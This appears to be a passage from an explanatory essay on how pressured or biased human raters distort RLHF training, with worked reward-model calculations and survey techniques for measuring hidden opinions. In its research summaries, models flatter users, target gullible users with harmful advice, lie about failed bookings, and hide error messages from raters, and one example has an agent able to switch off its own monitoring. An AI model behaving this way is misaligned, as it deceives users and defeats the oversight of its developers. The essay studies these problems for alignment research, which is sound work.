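| User attached to a chatbot | Losing it or seeing it change | Too kind to it and too harsh on its replacement |
| Rater on a short contract | The next batch of work | Toward the answer she thinks the reviewer expects |
| Programmer who relies on an AI assistant | Speed and comfort at work | Possibly too favourable in surveys, but missing from trials without AI, which then understate its benefits |
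| Employee with an AI-use target | Her performance review | Overstates how much she uses AI and how much it helps |
| Freelancer whose client distrusts AI | Her reputation | Understates how much she uses AI and how much it helps |
| Manager who has relied on the system for years | Having to reopen old decisions | Dismisses reports of faults |

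## Working out what distorted ratings do to a trained model

An organiser who knows which evaluators are under pressure, and how that pressure biases their ratings, can estimate how the ratings will affect a model trained on them. The damage depends more on whether the wrong ratings err in the same direction than on how many there are, so a minority of frightened raters can reverse what a model learns from everyone else, whereas careless raters mostly weaken it.

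### From raters' choices to a model's behaviour

Suppose people often ask a chatbot whether they can trust it to check the dose of a medicine. A candid answer (A) says the chatbot makes mistakes and suggests asking a pharmacist. A flattering answer (B) says the chatbot is highly reliable. The developer shows raters many such pairs, and a rater with nothing at stake chooses A 70% of the time.

RLHF usually converts such choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for scoring things that people have compared in pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the mathematics. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

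$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. If A wins 70% of the time, the gap between the rewards must be ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

To find the rewards, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible over *n* comparisons:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(\text{chosen}_i \succ \text{rejected}_i)$$

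A choice adds more to the loss when the reward model gave it a lower probability. For the medicine question, the loss is smallest when the gap is 0.85.

In the last step of RLHF, β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, though some papers use the same letter for its inverse. If training works perfectly, the chatbot gives answer *y* with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

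where π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model's probability and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by *e* to the power of the gap divided by β. With a β of 0.1, the honest gap raises the odds about 4,800-fold. A chatbot that started out giving both answers equally often would end up giving the candid one 99.98% of the time. Raters chose it only 70% of the time, but training with a small β strongly favours whichever answer has the higher reward. With a β of 1, the chatbot would match the raters' 70%.

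### When some raters are under pressure

Now suppose that 30% of the raters depend on the developer for their next contract and always choose the flattering answer. The other 70% choose the candid answer 70% of the time, so it wins 49% of all comparisons. The gap in reward scores becomes −0.04, which means the reward model scores the flattering answer slightly higher, even though every rater would usually choose the candid one if no contract depended on it.

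If those 30% instead have no settled view, like Sunita in the hospital example, and answer at random, the gap shrinks but keeps its sign. They choose the candid answer half the time, so it wins 64% of all comparisons and the gap is 0.58.

| Raters | A wins | Reward gap | Training multiplies A's odds by | Trained chatbot gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 70% | 0.85 | 4,800 | 99.98% |
| 30% answer at random | 64% | 0.58 | 315 | 99.7% |
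| 10% always choose B | 63% | 0.53 | 205 | 99.5% |
| 20% always choose B | 56% | 0.24 | 11 | 92% |
| 30% always choose B | 49% | −0.04 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 40% always choose B | 42% | −0.32 | 0.04 | 4% |

The table assumes a β of 0.1 and a chatbot that starts with even odds, and the odds are calculated from unrounded gaps. The sign flips once 28.6% of raters always choose B, because 70% of the remaining 71.4% is half of all ratings. Pressure is most dangerous on questions that honest raters find close, because fewer raters have to give in to it to flip the sign. If honest raters chose the candid answer 90% of the time, it would take 44% of raters to flip the sign, but if they chose it only 55% of the time, it would take 9%.

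The change is also sudden. With 20% of raters under pressure, the chatbot still gives the candid answer 92% of the time, and a developer could reasonably conclude that a few timid raters do no harm. If a round of job cuts then raised the share to 40%, the next version would almost never give the candid answer.

These figures assume perfect training on one kind of question. Real training is imperfect, and a real reward model has to fit many kinds of prompt at once, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* works through a milder case, in which strain on the raters shifts their preferences from an even split to 53 to 47. With a β of 0.1, the resulting reward gap of only 0.12 would still more than triple the odds of the favoured answer.

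### Why more ratings don't help

Collecting more ratings reduces random error. With 100 ratings, the measured win rate for the candid answer is typically off by about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 by about half a point. But if 30% of the raters are under pressure, the estimate approaches 49% rather than 70%. With a million ratings, the developer could be almost certain that its raters prefer the flattering answer.

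The developer may also underestimate its margins of error. Raters often share an employer, and anything that worries one of them may worry the rest. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* illustrates the effect with a standard formula from survey research. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the correlation among actual RLHF raters.

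Testing the reward model may not reveal the distortion. Developers can test it on ratings held out of training, but if the same workforce supplied those ratings, a high score means only that the model predicts the distorted choices well. A 49 to 51 split in the ratings also looks exactly like an honest difference of opinion.

Comparisons record which answer a rater chose, but not why. *Alignment Tampering* shows how this can distort training even when raters are under no pressure. If a model's biased answers are also better written, raters will choose them for their quality, and the reward model will credit the bias too. In the paper's experiments, training then amplified biases including brand promotion and sexist propaganda. Frightened raters could have a similar effect. A reward model might learn from the medicine question that admitting mistakes lowers the reward, and apply this to questions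 that no rater has seen.

### Generosity that cancels and pressure that doesn't

Some distortion is harmless in training. If a rater values every answer two points too highly, the gap between any two answers stays the same. Liu and colleagues explain that comparisons can reveal only differences between rewards, so a general wish to be kind to the system cancels out, like Nove's equal cheating.

Evaluators who all inflate their scores by the same amount can still mislead a developer that uses the scores directly. If a model may be released once its average score passes eight out of ten, it meets that threshold more easily when every evaluator adds two points. Inflation also hides differences near the top of the scale, because an honest eight and an honest ten both become tens.

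The pressure on raters usually depends on the subject. A rater who fears losing work can compare two soup recipes honestly, but not two answers when one admits a fault in her client's product. If only 2% of comparisons involve such subjects, the reward model could be accurate on the other 98% and look excellent on average. A developer is more likely to notice the problem if it examines ratings separately for each sensitive subject, especially its own products and their safety.

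### Raters who prefer agreement

None of the best-known experiments on biased ratings manipulated fear or dependence. They can show what happens to a model when ratings are biased in one direction, but not how much fear would bias them.

Much of this research concerns sycophancy, in which the system flatters the user, rather than evaluators flattering the system. In an influential early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset for 23 features, then tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

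The researchers then wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and compared sycophantic answers, which convincingly agreed with the user, with answers that corrected the mistake and explained why. Five crowd-workers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Optimising answers against that reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

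Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They prove that gentle training makes a model more sycophantic if agreeing with users' mistakes earns a higher average reward than correcting them, and less sycophantic if it earns a lower one. To test this, they took a set of questions in which the user was wrong, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with public reward models. Agreement earned more on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When they had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

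The same rule should apply if fear tilts the rewards, but a developer can't apply it just by counting wins. Suppose flattering answers win 60% of comparisons in nine kinds of pair and 1% in a tenth. The average reward gap still favours candid answers, because the large gap in the tenth kind outweighs the small gaps in the other nine combined.

More recent evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than the early work implied. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human comparisons. In the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had studied, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a lead of 10.6 percentage points. The lead was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of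 the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected ratings in five countries. Often the user was right, so agreement was appropriate.

When users made mistaken moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. The people, questions and instructions all differed, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. But Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favored agreement with no obvious reason to be afraid, so a developer that finds a similar preference among its own raters can't treat it as proof that they were under pressure.

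### A small group that the model can recognise

In the medicine example, pressured raters changed the chatbot's preferred answer only once they made up 28.6% of all raters. A much smaller group can be enough if the model can identify its members. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on reactions to its answers from users simulated by other AI models. These reactions resemble the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI added to GPT-4o.

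Some of the simulated users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, such as support for going back to drugs. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from notes about their character. It gave them harmful advice and behaved properly with everyone else. In the formula, notes about a user are part of the prompt, so honest users' ratings don't offset the distorted ratings on prompts that describe these users.

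The researchers had limited success in preventing this. Safety examples made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even at 75% of the training data, but they improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Removing conversations that an AI judge considered harmful worked better in some settings. In a booking task, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking people out of booking.

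The simulated users were gullible rather than frightened, so the experiment can't show how people who fear or depend on a system would rate it. But it shows that a large majority of honest users offers little protection once a model has information about individuals. Paid raters are safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about them.

### Honest raters who see too little

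Lang and colleagues prove that raters who see only part of a system's work can teach it to mislead. In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages. A rater who sees no message about a program can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. If she thinks concealment is unlikely, ordinary RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. In a similar task where silence normally means success, a rater who is too suspicious of silence can teach the agent to produce long logs that she doesn't want to read.

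Lang and colleagues used simulated raters whose beliefs they had set, so their experiments test the logic of the problem rather than how people behave. The same logic applies to frightened raters. A reward model can predict all their choices perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour, because the training method assumes that people choose whatever is actually better.

### Random error that leans one way

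Raters without settled views may do more damage than the random raters in the medicine example, because the inconsistent annotators in Ghafouri and colleagues' study tended to be lenient. Inconsistency and average harm rating had a correlation of −0.65. If the 30% of raters who choose at random in the example picked the candid answer only 30% of the time instead of half, its overall win rate would fall from 64% to 58%.

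Screening out such raters in advance would be difficult, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings, so their study doesn't show whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. They also didn't vary the pressure on the annotators, so the leniency they found could have many causes.

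Almog's experiment comes closer to testing pressure. It varied whether someone who could influence freelancers' next job saw how they had worked. A researcher could use the same design with preference ratings and train a separate reward model on each group's ratings. Comparing the two models would show how much of the distortion reaches a trained model.

### Correcting for each rater's bias

A developer that knew 30% of its raters always chose the flattering answer could recover the honest win rate by dividing 49% by 0.7, which gives 70%. This correction depends on an accurate estimate of the share of such raters. Assuming 20% would give 61%, and assuming 40% would give 82%. If no rater was under pressure and opinion was split 49 to 51, the correction would show a strong preference for candour that didn't exist. The developer can't distinguish these cases from the win rate alone, so it needs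 other evidence, such as an anonymous survey.

A common approach is to give each rater a reliability score, which multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. A rater with a high score makes choices that follow the rewards closely, and one with a score near zero chooses almost at random. This model describes Sunita well, but a positive score can't describe a rater who usually picks the answer she privately thinks is worse. A negative score would mean that she did so on every subject, including neutral ones such as soup recipes. Liu and colleagues describe newer versions in which reliability varies with the type of prompt. These still can't separate pressure from genuine preference if every rater feels the same pressure, so the developer needs some raters it knows are free of it.

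*PEBS* (2026) corrects for differences in how raters use a scale, such as always scoring high or using only a narrow range. It estimates a separate shift and stretch for each rater. This helps with generous raters, but it applies the same adjustment to all of a rater's scores, and a frightened rater may be generous only about her client's products.

Lang and colleagues tried building the rater's beliefs into the calculation. This produced the best behaviour in three of four tests where ordinary RLHF produced the wrong behaviour, though they attribute one of the successes to luck. They knew exactly what their simulated raters believed, but a developer correcting for fear in the same way would have to know what each rater expected to happen to her after each answer, which she might be unwilling to say.

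### Giving some raters more influence

A developer can give some raters' judgments more weight than others' instead of correcting the raters. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is and adjusts how strongly each comparison affects training. The method needs several people to rate the same item, and very few public datasets provide this.

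A method that infers reliability from the ratings alone has to assume that good raters are consistent or tend to agree with one another. Paul, the nurse who always gives a nine, would count as reliable. In the medicine example, the raters under pressure choose the flattering answer every time, while each honest rater's choices vary between comparisons. If the developer counted the pressured raters' choices twice for being consistent, the candid answer would win 38% of comparisons instead of 49%, and the trained chatbot would give it less than 1% of the time.

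Questions with known answers are a better guide to distortion, provided they cover the subjects on which raters feel pressure. For instance, a developer could ask raters to judge an answer that makes a provably false claim about the developer's product. A rater who spots false claims everywhere else but approves this one may be afraid to criticise the product.

### Limiting what one rater can change

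Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who lie to steer the trained model towards their own tastes. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by lying. The existing methods they examined were not strategyproof, and in the worst case a single dishonest rater could ruin the result.

Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method, meaning one in which no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case, where *k* is the number of raters.

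Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a compromise. Their method estimates a reward function for each rater and uses the median of the estimates, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. Raters then have little to gain by lying, but only under strong assumptions. Each rater's rewards must be a weighted sum of known features, the developer must be able to adjust those features independently, and each rater must judge a wide enough range of behaviour.

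This theory doesn't cover fear, because a frightened rater is trying to keep her job rather than steer the model. Reducing her influence on the model doesn't make honest answers safer for her while her client can still read them.

The median could still help with fear, although its designers meant it to solve another problem. In the medicine example, 70% of the raters would each have an estimated gap of around 0.85, so the median would also be positive despite the 30% under pressure. This stops working once more than half the raters are under pressure. It can also fail if honest raters have fixed but different views. If 70% of the honest raters always preferred the candid answer and 30% always preferred the flattering one, only 49% of all raters would prefer the candid answer, and the median would favour the flattering one.

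### Replacing people with AI raters

An AI rater doesn't need the income or the next contract. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for taking feedback from explicit rules or other models to avoid inheriting raters' biases. Anthropic already used AI judgements of harmlessness for Claude 2's reward model. But a developer that switches to AI raters is assuming that neither their training nor their instructions contain the distortion it wants to avoid. An AI rater trained on timid people's choices will probably make similar ones.

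Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how an AI judge's grading instructions affect sycophancy in the trained model. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to make the judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and turned each into grading rules. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rules that either emphasised a value or suppressed it. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising these values produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than suppressing them. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. The difference for the 20 chosen values was modest even though they were selected to produce it, and the researchers tested only one model.

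Someone at the company still has to write or approve the AI judge's grading rules, and that person may be as worried about displeasing the company as any rater. If that worry makes the rules too cautious, it affects every rating the judge gives. Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't help, because it will tend to make the same mistake each time.

Instructions are easier to check than a rater's private motives because other people can read them. An outside reviewer who suspects that a line protects the company's reputation can delete it, run the ratings again and see which answers now score higher.

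## Measuring and reducing what raters hold back

An organiser can estimate how many raters are holding back by asking the same question in ways that leave them more or less exposed, then comparing the answers. Some of these methods cost almost nothing, while others need more than a thousand people.

It helps to check first whether raters' answers are likely to differ from what they think. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a question's sensitivity distorts someone's answer only under four conditions. She must have in mind someone who might judge or punish her, think that this person could learn or guess her answer, think she knows which answer the person wants, and expect bad consequences for giving a different one. A rater who can't tell which of two summaries her client prefers doesn't meet the third condition, so the organiser can ask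 her directly which one she thinks is better.

### Asking under different conditions

The simplest test compares named answers with anonymous ones. Suppose a developer asks 400 raters to score a system out of ten and picks half of them at random to sign their names. The named raters give it 7.9 on average and the anonymous ones 7.1, so signing adds about 0.8 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, the margin of error is about 0.4, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer has to pick the signers at random because raters who volunteer to sign probably have less to fear.

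This test will understate the gap if raters don't believe they are anonymous, and they may have good reason to doubt it. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that supposedly anonymous worker IDs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, could reveal who the workers were. It also cites a finding that ZIP code, gender and date of birth are enough to identify 87% of Americans. An organiser who doesn't need such details shouldn't collect them, since raters may not trust a promise to ignore them.

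The organiser can also vary who sends the questionnaires. The developer might send half and a university the other half, provided that the university really is running its half. If raters found out that questionnaires had been falsely labelled as the university's, their trust could be destroyed.

Raters may still be holding back even if the two sets of answers match. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (Shen and Truex, 2020) cites experiments in China in which people did not give more politically correct answers when told that a survey was affiliated with the Communist Party. Perhaps they weren't afraid, or assumed that the party could read any survey. Blair and colleagues found that people who answered the Afrobarometer, a series of African opinion surveys, had very different ideas about who was behind it. Raters' ideas probably vary too, so an organiser should ask them who they think will see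 their answers.

### Looking at who declines to answer

Some people would rather skip a question than lie. Shen and Truex used this tendency to compare countries in the World Values Survey. For each country, they took the share of people who gave no answer or said "don't know" to questions about the government, democracy and human rights, and subtracted the share who did so on harmless questions, such as how satisfied they were with their lives. They subtracted the second share to account for people who skip questions because they have no opinion.

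The difference averaged 2.2 percentage points in authoritarian countries and 1.4 in full democracies. China had some of the highest figures, but most authoritarian countries were within the normal range for democracies. Shen and Truex conclude that people in many of these countries may not be faking support as widely as outsiders assume. But someone who thinks silence looks disloyal will answer with praise, so a low refusal rate is only weak evidence of honesty. The survey also did not cover some of the harshest regimes, such as North Korea.

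A developer whose rating tool has a "skip" button can use data it already has to check whether raters skip comparisons about its own products more often. If they skip 9% of those and 4% of equally difficult comparisons about other subjects, the developer should find out why. Skipping can also bias the remaining answers. Suppose 20 out of 100 raters think a system is unsafe, and 10 of those 20 skip the question while everyone else answers. Only 10 of the 90 answers then express concern, so the developer sees 11% instead of 20%.

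### List experiments

A list experiment lets people admit to a view without anyone learning that they hold it. The organiser randomly divides raters into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I usually work in the evening" and "I have used this system outside work". The other group sees the same four plus a fifth, "I think this system is unsafe to release". Everyone reports how many statements are true for them, but not which ones.

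If the averages are 2.10 and 2.45, the fifth statement accounts for the extra 0.35, so about 35% of raters hold the concern. If only 12% admit it when asked directly, about 23% of all raters are hiding it.

These estimates are imprecise because the harmless statements add a lot of noise. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{500} + \frac{1}{500}} \approx 0.12$$

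So the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 47%, still well above 12%. With 20 people in each group, the margin of error is 62 points, which makes the result useless.

Blair and colleagues calculate that under typical conditions a list experiment needs 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. With 1,000 people, a list experiment gets closer to the truth than a direct question only if the direct answers are wrong by more than about 5.5 points. They reviewed 264 list experiments and found that 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have done better.

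An organiser can halve the variance by giving everyone two lists with different harmless statements. Half of the raters see the sensitive statement in the first list, and the other half see it in the second.

The harmless statements also need careful choice, because a rater who agrees with all four would have to answer "five" to admit her concern, which would reveal it. The list should therefore include some statements that few people agree with and some that rarely apply to the same person.

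### Randomised response

Randomised response, which dates from a 1965 paper by Warner, uses chance to disguise individual answers. In a common version, each rater privately tosses a coin before answering a question such as "Have you rated this system higher than you thought it deserved?" She says "yes" if the coin lands heads and answers honestly if it lands tails, so nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission or was required by the coin.

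The organiser can still work out the overall figure. If *p* is the true share of raters who have inflated a rating, the share who say "yes" is

$$0.5 + 0.5p$$

If 60% say "yes", *p* is 20%. With 1,000 raters, the margin of error is about 6 points, half that of the list experiment above with the same number of raters. A direct question would have a margin of about 2.5 points if everyone answered it honestly.

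The weakness is that "no" remains the safest answer. In this example, a third of those who say "yes" have inflated a rating, while nobody who follows the rules and says "no" has done so. An honest rater whose coin lands heads may therefore dislike saying "yes" to something she never did. If a tenth of all raters, guilty or not, ignored the coin and said "no", the share saying "yes" would fall from 60% to 54%. The organiser would then estimate that only 8% had inflated a rating, less than half the true figure. The same kind of random noise can protect incident reports, but people must again accept that some will be false.

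### Results from Russia and China

Researchers have often used list experiments to study opinions of governments that people have reason to fear. Blair and colleagues combined 21 studies in which researchers expected people to exaggerate their support for authoritarian regimes. Direct questions overstated support by 14 points on average, although the gap varied widely. In 13 studies where researchers expected people to hide criticism, direct questions understated it by 8 points. Blair and colleagues were surprised to find little or no gap for racial and religious prejudice.

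Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*, surveyed 3,000 people less than six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The participants worked on Toloka, a Russian platform for paid online tasks, so their situation was similar to that of many AI raters. When asked directly, 68% said they supported the actions of the Russian armed forces, but the list experiment put support at 53%. The figures were 66% and 46% among people who disliked taking risks, but differed little among people more willing to take them, which suggests that fear explains at least part of the gap.

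Fear was probably not the only cause. In a follow-up, 87% of people who got most of their news from television said they supported the war when asked directly, but in the list experiment their support was similar to everyone else's. Chapkovski and Schaub think some of these viewers were conforming to what they thought was the acceptable opinion. Their later published version, which used different data, found a gap of about 10 points.

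Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 people in China soon after the government removed presidential term limits. The gap between direct and list answers was about 5 points for trust in local government, 14 for trust in the central government and 23 for support for removing term limits. The gap an organiser measures on a harmless feature of an AI system may therefore differ from the gap on safety.

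### When people miscount

A gap between direct and list answers doesn't prove that people were lying. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real*, asked Russians how many politicians on a list they supported. Some lists included Vladimir Putin and others didn't. In January 2015 the list estimate of Putin's support was 5 points below the direct one. By June 2022 the gap was 21 points, which seemed to show that a fifth of Russians were hiding their opposition.

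But Frye and colleagues also ran the experiment with Fidel Castro, the late Cuban leader, whom Russians had no obvious reason to fear criticising. Castro's support was 14 points lower in the list experiment than in the direct question. In 2021, they had found a 22-point gap for the long-dead Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. They attribute these gaps to artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount as a list gets longer.

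| Question | Direct | List | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for Russian forces' actions in Ukraine, 2022 (Chapkovski and Schaub) | 68% | 53% | 15 |
| Trust in China's central government, 2018 (Nicholson and Huang) | 90% | 77% | 14 |
| Trust in Chinese local government, 2018 (Nicholson and Huang) | 72% | 67% | 5 |
| Support for removing China's presidential term limit, 2018 (Nicholson and Huang) | 60% | 37% | 23 |
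| Support for Putin, 2022 (Frye and colleagues) | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Support for Castro among Russians, 2022 (Frye and colleagues) | 54% | 40% | 14 |

Frye and colleagues think that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't be sure. Puzzlingly, there was almost no gap for the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Perhaps he had hidden supporters who offset the undercounting, or perhaps undercounting varies between politicians. Undercounting could also explain part of the gap in the survey about the war, but it explains less well why that gap was concentrated among cautious people, unless they are also worse at counting.

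Longer lists can also push the estimate up. *Placebo statements in list experiments* (2020) reports that adding an item raised people's counts in Singapore simply because the list was longer. Carelessness is one possible reason. A rater who picks a number at random from 0 to 4 gives 2 on average, while one who picks from 0 to 5 gives 2.5. The organiser would take the extra 0.5 to mean that 50% of careless raters hold the concern. If the true figure were 10% and a fifth of raters answered at random, the estimate would be 18%.

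In *Dealing with measurement error in list experiments*, Agerberg and Tannenberg (2021) warn that random answers like these can severely bias the results. One proposed remedy is to add a statement that must be false, such as "I was born on the Moon", to the shorter list. Both lists are then the same length, so careless raters no longer create a difference between them. In the example, however, the estimate would be 8% instead of 10%, because it would leave out the careless raters who hold the concern.

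Carelessness probably doesn't explain the whole gap in the earlier example, because about 60% of raters would have to answer at random to turn a true 12% into 35%. Undercounting would make the concern look rarer than it is. An organiser can test for both problems, as Frye and colleagues did, by running a second list with an extra statement that nobody has reason to lie about. If direct and list answers differ for that statement too, the difference comes from the method.

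Bursztyn and colleagues looked at studies that checked people's answers against records of what they had done. They report that list experiments and randomised response sometimes failed to make answers more accurate, because the instructions confused people or made the question seem more sensitive. A rater who has never worried about her answers may start to wonder why she needs a coin flip to protect her. A trial with a few dozen people is too small to measure how much raters hold back, but it can show whether they understand the instructions.

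### Adjustments after the survey

If some groups are underrepresented among the people who answered, the organiser can give those groups' answers more weight afterwards. When Chapkovski and Schaub weighted their Russian sample by gender, age and education, support for the war rose to 71% in the direct question and 61% in the list experiment, and the gap shrank from 15 points to 10. They didn't rely on these figures, because online workers may differ from other Russians in ways that weighting can't correct.

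Extra information can also make a list experiment more precise. Blair and colleagues describe a method that uses the list only for people who don't admit to the sensitive view when asked directly, assuming that anyone who admits to it is telling the truth. The method cut the variance by 12% to 50%.

Latent profile analysis, a newer approach that works on ordinary surveys, sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. Suppose 55% of raters praise a system throughout and 15% criticise it throughout. The other 30% call it safe but say they wouldn't let a relative use it and check everything it writes. This last group may be hiding doubts when asked directly about safety, but they could also sincerely think the system is safe enough for other people. And anyone who hides their doubts in every answer will be grouped with the raters who praise the system. The method is therefore better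 at finding questions that need a closer look than at identifying people who lie.

### Hiding ratings until both sides have rated

Measuring the gap doesn't make it any safer to be honest, but an organiser can sometimes reduce the danger by changing when people see the ratings.

Online marketplaces faced this problem early. On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other, and a seller could wait for the buyer's rating and retaliate against a bad one. Buyers who expected this had a reason to stay quiet or rate generously. In laboratory experiments, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels found that hiding the two sides' ratings until both had submitted them reduced retaliation. Fradkin and co-authors tested the same change on Airbnb, where guests and hosts review each other, and it reduced retaliation there too.

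A company that employs AI raters could copy this where raters and their supervisors assess each other, by releasing both assessments together once neither person can change them. That would prevent a supervisor from retaliating in the same round's assessment. But unlike a guest, who may never meet the same host again, a rater may have the same supervisor next week, and that supervisor could still give her less work. To prevent that, the company would also have to combine many raters' assessments before the supervisor sees them.

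The same principle applies to a chatbot that can read a user's ratings. If the developer withholds them until the conversation ends, the user needn't worry that the chatbot will argue with her or become less helpful. But this only postpones the problem if the chatbot remembers her the next time she uses it.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Another way to encourage honesty is to pay for it, even when nobody can check the answers. Prelec proposed a method in 2004 called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how other people will answer it. She earns points for an accurate prediction, and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The score for her own answer *k* is

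$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who gave that answer and $\bar{y}_k$ is the average prediction of that share (a geometric average).

This works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose the raters all start out believing that either 60% or 30% of them share a concern about a system, with equal probability. A rater who has the concern takes this as a sign that it is common, and now thinks the higher figure is twice as likely as the lower one. She therefore expects 50% to share it, while a rater without the concern expects only 41%. If everyone else answers honestly, a rater with the concern can expect these scores:

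| True share with the concern | If she admits it | If she denies it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| 30% | −0.37 | 0.22 |
| Her expected score | 0.05 | −0.12 |

A rater who has the concern does better by admitting it. If 60% of raters really share it, the average prediction of that share across all raters is only 46.1%, because those without the concern expect it to be rarer. Raters who admit to it are then rewarded because their answer is more common than predicted.

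Honesty pays only if there are many raters who start from the same beliefs and treat their own views as evidence of what the others think. Each must also expect the rest to be honest, and must care only about her own score. A frightened rater doesn't meet the last condition. If honesty has an expected cost of £4, as it did for the rater who risked losing future work, the bonus would have to exceed about £23 a point to make up for it. Paying the bonus also normally requires a record of her answers, which may frighten her more. The method therefore suits raters who might be lazy or want to please better than raters who are afraid.

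The prediction question can be useful even without payment. Suppose raters predict that 10% of their colleagues think a system is unsafe, but 35% say so anonymously. The raters with doubts probably underestimate how many colleagues share them, as in Kuran's false consensus. If the organiser publishes both figures, some of these raters may start to speak openly.

### Choosing a method for a crowd or a small team

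The right method depends partly on why people hold back. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend the strongest available anonymity when people fear punishment, and methods such as list experiments when they mainly worry about what others will think. People who don't want to admit something even to themselves may answer more honestly if the question is about other people or its wording makes the awkward answer sound normal.

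The number of people matters at least as much.

| Method | Crowd of raters | Team of about ten |
|---|---|---|
| Named against anonymous answers | Works with a few hundred people | Too few to compare, and colleagues may recognise each other's style |
| Varying who asks | Works with a few hundred people | An outsider can interview everyone |
| Counting skipped questions | Nearly free if the data exist | Can only suggest subjects to ask about |
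| List experiment | Needs 1,000 people or more, and a large gap | Useless |
| Randomised response | Needs several hundred people who understand and trust it | Useless |
| Hiding ratings until all are in | Useful where people rate each other | Useful, if everyone writes down a view before the discussion |
| Bayesian truth serum | Possible where people have little to fear | Unsuitable, because it needs many people |

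A small team can hold a secret ballot instead. In the earlier panel, all ten evaluators shared a concern but only one voiced it. A secret ballot they trusted would have produced ten votes against release.

A unanimous result would tell the raters' manager how each of them had voted. To avoid this, whoever counts the votes could announce only whether at least three people think the system is unsafe. The team should agree on that number in advance, and the person counting should be someone the manager can't pressure. If at least three people think the system is unsafe, the manager learns that there is a serious doubt to investigate, but not whether three people share it or all ten.

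## Protecting red-teamers and staff who report incidents

A manager can learn from a secret ballot that some people doubt a system. But a red-teamer who finds a specific fault wants it fixed, and fixing it can expose her. Suppose only four people have tested whether an agent can switch off its own monitoring. One of them reports that it can, and a week later the company delays the launch. The product manager never sees the report, but he knows from the delay that one of the four wrote it, and he can probably guess who. A promise to keep her name secret therefore doesn't help much.

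### Why a predictable response discourages reports

Chassang and Padró I Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model this problem. An authority relies on a witness to learn whether somebody is misbehaving. The offender can't see what the witness reports, but he can see whether the authority intervenes, and he threatens to punish her if it does. If the authority intervenes after every complaint and never otherwise, the threat keeps the witness quiet, so the authority does nothing and the offender never has to carry it out.

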